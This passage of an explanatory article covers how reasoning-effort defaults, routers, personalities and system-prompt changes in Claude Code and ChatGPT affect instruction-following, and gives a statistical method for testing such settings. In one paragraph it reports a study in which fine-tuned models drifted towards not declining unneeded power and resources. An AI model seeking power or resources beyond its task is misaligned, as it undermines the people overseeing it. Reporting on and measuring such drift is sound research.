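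Anthropic's three causes may not account for everything users saw, because Laurenzo dates the start of the shift to late February, before Anthropic lowered the default. Her own work may have changed, or something else in Claude Code may have contributed. One candidate is adaptive reasoning, which came with Opus 4.6 in early February and lets the model decide how much to reason.

Anthropic has promised to test every change to Claude Code's system prompt more broadly, have more staff use the public version, and release risky changes gradually. Gradual release should help the company catch mistakes before they reach everyone. But two customers with identical settings can then have different versions on the same day, which makes it harder for them to work out what has changed.

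### Most people keep the default

Anthropic announced the lower effort level in a dialog inside Claude Code. After complaints, it added notices at startup and a more visible effort selector, but most users stayed on medium (Anthropic doesn't give a percentage). But many users, according to Nolan, complained that the company had not drawn attention to the change. Some couldn't have acted on a notice anyway, because in mid-April Pro subscribers couldn't change the default in Claude's desktop app or in Cowork, a related product that Anthropic says the changes also affected.

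People may keep a default because they are happy with it, because they never noticed it, or because they take it as advice, so the number who keep it doesn't show how many are satisfied. Taking it as advice would be reasonable in Claude's app, where "Default" marks the level Anthropic recommends. Users told Anthropic they wanted high effort as the default and would lower it for simple tasks, yet most of those on medium didn't raise it. The users who complained may not have been typical.

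There is little public data on how many people change an effort setting. The closest figures come from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in August 2025, when GPT-5 had just begun choosing automatically between a fast model and a reasoning model. In a post that Willison (2025) quoted, he said the share of users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1 per cent to 7 per cent among free users, and from 7 to 24 per cent among Plus subscribers.

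Before the change, about 93 per cent of Plus subscribers did not use a reasoning model on an average day, although they could pick one from a menu. Some of them presumably had nothing hard to ask. The figures also measure models used, not settings changed, and curiosity about a new product may have added to the rise. Even so, the company's default seems to determine how much reasoning most people get on most days.

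That gives the company's own interests a lot of influence. A subscriber pays a flat fee, so extra reasoning costs the company money, whereas an API customer pays for every token. Users suspected that Anthropic had lowered the default because it was short of computing power, which Anthropic denied. It said it had chosen medium effort to reduce delays and help subscribers stay within their usage limits. But those limits exist partly because computing power is expensive, so Anthropic's own explanation also involved cost. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* adds that Anthropic's head of growth has acknowledged a mismatch between its subscriptions and the heavy use that now comes with coding tools.

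### Letting software or the model decide

GPT-5 made the choice automatically with a router, which is software that examines a request and picks a model to answer it. With adaptive reasoning, a single model handles every request and decides how much to reason.

The case for either is that most people can't make the choice well. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* argues that many users don't know ChatGPT contains different models, and that those who do often can't tell which suits their question. A conversation can also mix trivial and difficult requests, and few people would move a slider before each message.

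OpenAI's router was still unpopular. The Decoder reported that some users suspected it of steering expensive requests to cheaper models. OpenAI soon let people choose between Auto, Fast and Thinking modes, and said it had fixed faults in the routing. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, told Fortune (2025) that he believed the router sometimes sent parts of one query to different models, though he couldn't confirm it. If he was right, some answers were produced under more than one setting.

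On 11 December 2025, OpenAI removed the router for free users and for subscribers to Go, its cheapest plan, and gave them the fast model unless they asked for reasoning. It said the aim was to give users more control, according to Storyboard18's *ChatGPT free users shifted to GPT-5.2 Instant* (2025). A source told *WIRED* that the router had reduced ChatGPT's daily users because a reasoning model could take minutes to answer. Both explanations may be true. Neither involves the router choosing badly, so its removal is better evidence about users' patience than about the quality of automatic choices.

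Paying customers kept automatic switching for longer. In June 2026, OpenAI let Plus and Pro subscribers choose whether Instant could switch to a reasoning level, and on 14 September it retired the feature for them too, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*. ChatGPT can still switch on its own for safety reasons.

Anthropic has moved in the other direction and made adaptive reasoning permanent in Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. In both companies' products, the user or developer now picks a level and the model keeps some discretion within it.

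This arrangement is weak for instruction-following because a request can look easy and still contain a rule the model is likely to break. A birthday message of exactly 60 words needs little thought about its content, so a model that judges difficulty by content might not count the words. In Li and colleagues' self-selection experiment, models tended to make the opposite mistake and reason when it didn't help, but those were older models with no special training in when to reason.

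### The same choice can come to mean something else

Choosing a reasoning level by hand protects a user from a change of default, but the company can also change how much reasoning that level provides. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened reasoning at ChatGPT's Standard and Light levels for GPT-5.2 because it had seen that users preferred faster responses. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, it also shortened the Extended level by mistake, and restored it on 4 February. Users who had chosen Extended therefore got less reasoning under the same label for 25 days.

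OpenAI says it adjusts thinking times periodically and that they aren't directly comparable between models. In June it also renamed the Standard level to Medium and Extended to High, and removed Light.

A change of model can have the same effect. Claude Opus 5 runs at high effort by default and Opus 5.5 at medium, so if a developer has never set a level, her effort level drops when she switches from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5. Setting it to "high" avoids that drop but doesn't guarantee the same behaviour. For example, Anthropic calibrated the effort levels of Sonnet 5.5 differently from those of Sonnet 5, and tells developers to test them again.

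When Anthropic made xhigh the default effort level for Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, it moved existing users to xhigh only if they had never set a level themselves, according to *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code*. This respects deliberate choices but can leave users on a level they picked for an older model, so Anthropic advises them to experiment instead of carrying over the old setting.

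Default styles change as well. On 22 January 2026, OpenAI revised the system prompt for GPT-5.2 Instant's default personality to make the model more conversational. People who had never opened the personality menu got the new style.

Suppose the user with the flood report has a Plus subscription, chose Instant in July and left automatic switching on. In August, ChatGPT could have switched her request to a reasoning level. From mid-September, it would have answered without switching. She might then get a less carefully planned report from the same menu choice, with little reason to suspect the setting.

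### User, developer or model?

| Who chooses | Fit to different needs | Cost and delay | Predictability | Knowing what produced an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | Good, if she knows what the levels do | She decides whether to wait | Good until the company alters a level | She knows the level but not how much the model reasoned |
| Developer | One default for many people | Can be measured over many requests | Good if the default stays fixed | The developer can keep a record, which users may not see |
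| Model or router | Can vary with each request | Saves reasoning on easy requests | Weak, as similar requests may get different treatment | Often unclear to everyone |

The best reason to let users choose is that the text of a request doesn't show what is at stake. Two people can ask whether the same lease clause is enforceable, one out of curiosity and the other because they are about to sign. Only the second has reason to wait five minutes for a careful answer, and neither the developer nor the model can tell them apart. The risk is that users choose a setting once and forget about it. Claude Code's effort setting is "sticky", in Cherny's word, so a level someone picked for a quick task still applies in the next session.

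Developers are better placed to find out which setting works. A company whose product turns letters into database entries can run thousands of letters at each level and compare the errors, which no individual customer could do. It can then keep the setting fixed, which matters most when no one reads each result. In a discussion quoted by InfoQ, one programmer points out that a person at the keyboard notices a drop in quality and corrects it, while in an automated process the damage may only show up several tasks later.

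A developer's default suits the average request, and the tests used to choose it may be too narrow. Anthropic had more data and expertise than almost any other developer, yet within seven weeks it misjudged one default and approved a harmful style instruction. It also had a financial interest in the outcome, as any company selling flat-rate subscriptions does.

The model's one advantage is that it sees each request as it arrives. But it is the hardest of the three to hold to account, because it may treat two similar requests differently and the user can't easily find out. InfoQ also reports complaints on Reddit that Claude Code gives some tasks to Haiku, a smaller model, and that this shows only in the detailed logs. If so, a user who carefully chose a model and an effort level could be judging work that used neither.

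These strengths are compatible, since a developer can test a default, a user can override it, and the model can vary its reasoning within the chosen level. This works only if the company leaves explicit choices alone or tells the people who made them when the level changes. Critics of Anthropic asked for the same openness about system prompts, which can suddenly change a model's style for everyone.

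More notices would probably not be enough, since many people stayed on medium effort after Anthropic notified them. It would be more useful to attach a record to each answer listing the model, the effort level, the number of reasoning tokens and the version of the system prompt. Few people would usually read it, but a Claude Code user whose results got worse in March could have looked back and seen "medium" where earlier records listed "high". The record wouldn't have revealed the deleted reasoning, because every setting would have looked normal, but it would have given her reason to rule out the settings and look for a fault.

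## How can one test whether a setting changes how well instructions are followed?

A record of the settings behind each answer would show a Claude Code user that her effort level had dropped, but not whether the drop caused her bad results. To find that out, she would have to run the same prompts at both levels and compare the results prompt by prompt. The steps are the same for an effort level, a personality or a line in a system prompt:

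1. Fix the model version, the prompts and all other settings, and start each prompt in a new chat.
2. Run every prompt at least twice at the current setting, to see how many results flip when nothing changes.
3. Change one setting and check that the change reached the model.
4. Run the same prompts, equally often, at the new setting.
5. Score each constraint separately, and list answers that hit a token limit on their own.
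6. Count the flips in each direction.

The check in step 3 is needed because software sometimes drops a setting. According to UK AISI's manual for Inspect, requesting an effort level of "none" on Together, a service that hosts open models, doesn't turn reasoning off. Together has no such level, so Inspect leaves the value out and the model's default applies. A tester can catch this by comparing the number of reasoning tokens at the two settings.

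Changing one setting can also change another. Temperature controls how randomly the software picks each token. GPT-5.5 and later OpenAI models don't accept a temperature when they reason at their default effort, so Inspect drops it with a warning. Most of them do accept one when reasoning is off. If someone requested a temperature of 0 in every run, turning reasoning off would therefore also make that temperature take effect on most of these models.

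Each kind of behaviour should have its own score because an average can hide a large change in one of them. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained small open models on harmful medical advice and tested whether their behaviour changed on other subjects. In a preliminary run, the overall score across seven kinds of behaviour did not change, but the score for declining unneeded power and resources fell by about 18 points.

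### How many results flip when nothing changes?

A tester who runs each setting only once could easily mistake random variation of a few percentage points for an effect of the setting. Kaplan ran 40 combinations of model and settings twice each on 180 questions about self-interest, and the share of acceptable answers typically differed by about 3 percentage points between two runs of the same combination. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), ten identical runs of a coding agent solved between 28.8 and 32.4 per cent of their tasks.

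Results for individual items can also change between identical runs while the overall success rate stays about the same. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), GPT-5 wrote test cases for 43 software requirements three times. The success rate stayed close to 96 per cent, but only 33 of the requirements had the same number of valid test cases in all three runs.

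Setting the temperature to 0, so that the software always picks the highest-scoring token, doesn't remove this variation. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of it to other people's requests. A server processes requests in batches whose size depends on how busy it is, and the batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so the order can alter the total:

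- (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0
- 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

When two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the software picks, and the rest of the answer then differs too. The blog post *the hidden math bug that makes ai unpredictable* reports that Thinking Machines sent 1,000 identical requests to a large Qwen3 model and got 80 different answers, all of which began with the same 102 tokens.

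These differences can grow larger when a model reasons. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four small open models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of hardware and batch size. On 30 competition maths problems, the standard deviation of accuracy was 9.2 points for a reasoning model based on Qwen and 1.7 points for an ordinary Qwen model of similar size. In a set this small, 9.2 points is fewer than three answers, but the contrast is a good reason to repeat the runs at both the old and new settings.

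People who run open models on their own machines can remove the variation between runs that the server causes. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a mode that does this but runs about 34 per cent slower on average. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because doing so changes the behaviour being tested. With some models, including GPT-6 Astra, users can't lower the temperature anyway.

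A tester should count changes in results rather than changes in wording. In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 6 to 11 different versions of the code in each experiment, and every version was correct.

The repeated runs make it possible to separate the setting's effect on individual prompts from ordinary variation. Call the flip rate between two runs at the old setting *F*₁, the rate between two runs at the new setting *F*₂, and the rate between an old run and a new one *F*₁₂. Then

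excess flips = *F*₁₂ − (*F*₁ + *F*₂)/2

Suppose a prompt passes with probability *p* at the old setting and *q* at the new one. Two old runs disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), two new runs with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*), and an old and a new run with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*). Subtracting the average of the first two from the third leaves (*p* − *q*)², which is zero only if the setting made no difference to that prompt. If the three rates average 8, 10 and 12 per cent across prompts, noise accounts for 9 of the 12 points, and the remaining 3 imply that the setting has typically moved a prompt's chance of passing by about √0.03, or 17 points.

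Published studies rarely include the runs this calculation needs. Senthil Kumar repeated the Qwen3 comparison with two other random seeds (the numbers that start a computer's random choices), and the difference in pass rate between reasoning on and off changed by at most 0.55 points. This suggests the averages are stable, but it doesn't give a baseline flip rate, and a seed should have little influence when the software always picks the highest-scoring token.

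### Do more prompts improve than get worse?

McNemar's test, a standard method from 1947, checks for a net change using only the prompts that flipped. If the setting has no net effect, each flip is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. With *b* flips from pass to fail and *c* from fail to pass,

*z* = (*c* − *b*) / √(*b* + *c*)

By chance alone, *z* would lie beyond 1.96 in either direction about 5 per cent of the time, which is the usual threshold.

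Senthil Kumar's paper doesn't include this test, but it gives the rounded percentages of the 541 IFEval prompts on which results improved and worsened when reasoning was on. The counts and calculations below are based on those percentages.

| Model | Improved (*c*) | Worsened (*b*) | Flip rate | *z* | Net change, 95% range (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 26 | 29 | 10% | −3/√55 ≈ −0.4 | −3.2 to +2.1 |
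| Qwen3-1.7B | 45 | 64 | 20% | −19/√109 ≈ −1.8 | −7.3 to +0.3 |

Neither model shows a net change that is significant at the 5 per cent level. The larger model's split of 26 to 29 is one a fair coin could easily produce, however many prompts those 55 came from. The smaller model's split of 45 to 64 is stronger evidence of a change, and 44 to 65 would have crossed the threshold. One prompt's result shouldn't decide whether a setting works, so this is a reason to run more prompts.

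A *z* near zero doesn't prove that a setting is harmless either. Kaplan recommends stating how large a change the test could have missed, based on a 90 per cent range. On that basis, the net effect on Qwen3-14B is probably no more than 2.8 points in either direction, but the effect on Qwen3-1.7B could be as large as 6.7 points.

Together, the five Qwen3 models show about 154 improvements and 208 setbacks, or *z* ≈ −2.8. This suggests a small real loss, but the *z* value probably overstates the strength of the evidence because all five models answered the same 541 prompts. If a certain prompt tends to go wrong whenever a Qwen3 model reasons, its five setbacks are closer to one piece of evidence than to five.

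For a small test, an exact calculation replaces the formula. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a free program that switches to the exact calculation below 25 flips. A result can reach the 5 per cent level with as few as six flips, if all go in the same direction (2 × 0.5⁶ ≈ 0.03). Someone who tries ten prompts at each setting can therefore detect only a drastic change.

### How many prompts does a test need?

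The number depends on the flip rate *f* and on the smallest net change *δ* worth detecting. Miller gives a general formula. For one pass-or-fail result per prompt at each setting, it comes to roughly

*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × *f* / *δ*²

The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real change of size *δ*. If 12 per cent of prompts flip, detecting a net change of 3 percentage points takes about 1,050 prompts (7.85 × 0.12 / 0.03²).

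| Net change to detect | 12% of prompts flip | 20% of prompts flip |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 380 | 630 |
| 3 points | 1,050 | 1,750 |
| 1 point | 9,400 | 15,700 |

With IFEval's 541 prompts and a flip rate of 12 per cent, a single run at each setting can reliably detect only changes of about 4 points or more. The Qwen3 models lost between 0.6 and 3.5 points, so the benchmark was too small to show whether any one of them had really got worse.

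Running each prompt several times also makes it possible to detect smaller differences. In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Wang (2025) found in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that variation between answers to the same question usually adds more noise than the choice of questions, so averaging over repeats can make a comparison much more precise. With repeats, the tester compares each prompt's average pass rate at the two settings instead of using McNemar's test, which handles only one result per prompt at each setting.

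Ten answers to one prompt don't count as ten separate prompts, and neither do ten versions of the same question. Miller found that treating related answers as independent made one published benchmark look three times as precise as it was. Repeating prompts also can't show how the setting would affect kinds of request that the test left out.

### Testing several settings together

Settings can affect each other, so testing them one at a time may give the wrong result for the combination a person uses. To test three effort levels and two styles, a tester runs the same prompts under all six combinations. Yuan and colleagues did this with hardware, testing every combination of two chip types, two numbers of chips and three batch sizes.

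Imagine that the user with the flood report tests her request for at least 800 words this way and gets these pass rates:

| Style | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 84% | 87% | 88% |
| Efficient | 68% | 77% | 84% |

If she had started from Default at low effort and changed one setting at a time, she would have found that high effort adds 4 points and Efficient subtracts 16. She would then have predicted 72 per cent for Efficient at high effort by adding the two effects. The actual figure is 84, because high effort adds 16 points under Efficient instead of 4. This 12-point difference is called an interaction.

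An interaction is a difference between two differences, so measuring one takes roughly twice as many prompts as a simple comparison. Detecting an interaction of 3 points at a flip rate of 12 per cent takes about 2,100 prompts.

Comparing more combinations also produces more false alarms. Six combinations make 15 pairs, so if none of the settings had any effect, a 5 per cent threshold would still produce 0.75 false alarms on average. Holm's correction, which Chandrahas's program can apply, requires stronger evidence, starting with a threshold of 0.05/15 ≈ 0.003 for the pair with the smallest p-value. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient and limits the expected share of false alarms among the results that pass. The same problem arises when a tester examines all 25 of IFEval's constraint types separately. Choosing two or three comparisons in advance avoids most of these false alarms.

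A long system prompt has too many lines to test every combination. The practical alternative is to remove one line at a time and compare each shortened prompt with the full one, as Anthropic did when it investigated Claude Code. This can miss the effect of redundant lines. If a prompt contains both "Be concise" and "Keep answers short", removing only one may change nothing, even if removing both would change a lot. It helps to also remove related lines as a group.

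Any edit can flip some results, so the tester should also try a change that ought not to matter, such as replacing the line with an irrelevant one of similar length. Carlon and colleagues included a prompt with an irrelevant number when they tested instructions about token limits.

### Other explanations for a difference

**Answer length.** A setting may change results only because it makes answers longer. Besides matching answers by length, Senthil Kumar grouped prompts by the length of their answers with reasoning off, which turning reasoning on can't affect. The gains on planning constraints and losses on precision constraints mostly persisted across the groups. The median length is worth checking as well as the mean. On Qwen3-14B, reasoning lowered the median by 9 words but raised the mean by 11, so a minority of much longer answers must have raised the mean.

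For requests that a simple program can't check, testers often use another language model to grade the answers. These graders are inconsistent. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models had flip rates of 13.3 and 13.9 per cent when they judged the same material repeatedly. At temperature 0, the rates were 2.8 and 7.9 per cent. Random reversals add noise without favouring either setting, but a grader biased towards friendly answers would consistently favour the Friendly personality.

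Kaplan argues that a grader's biases cancel out if they are the same before and after a change. This is a good argument when the change is a model update, but a personality setting changes the quality that the grader may be biased about. One check is to rewrite some answers in the other style without changing their content, then see whether the grades change. Another is to have people score a sample without knowing the setting or the grader's verdict. Kaplan did this with 60 replies, although an AI assistant labelled all 60 and a person labelled only 20.

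Companies sometimes change a model without changing its name. Kirgis and colleagues, cited by Kaplan, tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. If a tester runs low effort in March and high effort in May, an update in between could be mistaken for an effect of effort. Alternating between the settings on the same day prevents this. It also spreads differences between servers across both settings. Those differences moved Kaplan's readings of an unchanged model by up to 3 points.

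**Cut-off answers.** The way a tester treats answers that hit a token limit can decide the result. Suppose 100 prompts give these results:

| | Pass | Fail | Cut off | Pass rate, all prompts | Pass rate, finished answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low effort | 84 | 16 | 0 | 84% | 84% |
| High effort | 80 | 8 | 12 | 80% | 91% |

High effort looks worse if the cut-off answers count as failures and better if the tester drops them. Neither figure is a fair measure, because the 12 cut-off answers probably come from the hardest prompts. The best remedy is to raise the limit and run all the prompts again at both settings. If the limit is part of the product, users will get the 80 per cent rate, and the tester should report the 12 cut-off answers alongside it.

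### Which setting to suspect

| Symptom | Setting to suspect | Check to run |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is complete but too short | A terse personality or an old custom instruction | Switch to Default, then remove custom instructions one at a time, with the effort unchanged |
| The answer stops mid-sentence or is empty | The token limit | See whether the tokens used equal the limit, then raise it |
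| Word counts or required sections are missing | Low effort, or reasoning switched off | Raise the effort one level and score only those constraints |
| Stray commas, or text after the required ending | High effort or a chatty personality | Change each separately and compare answer lengths |
| The answer agrees with the user's mistake | A warm personality | Ask with and without the mistake, under both Default and the warm personality |
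| The answer accepts a false premise | An instruction to be brief | Ask the same question without that instruction |
| Changing the effort makes no difference | A setting that never reached the model, or prompts that are too easy | Compare reasoning tokens, then try harder prompts |
| Results get worse though the user changed nothing | A new default, model version or system prompt | Rerun saved prompts with the effort set explicitly, and compare them with the old results |
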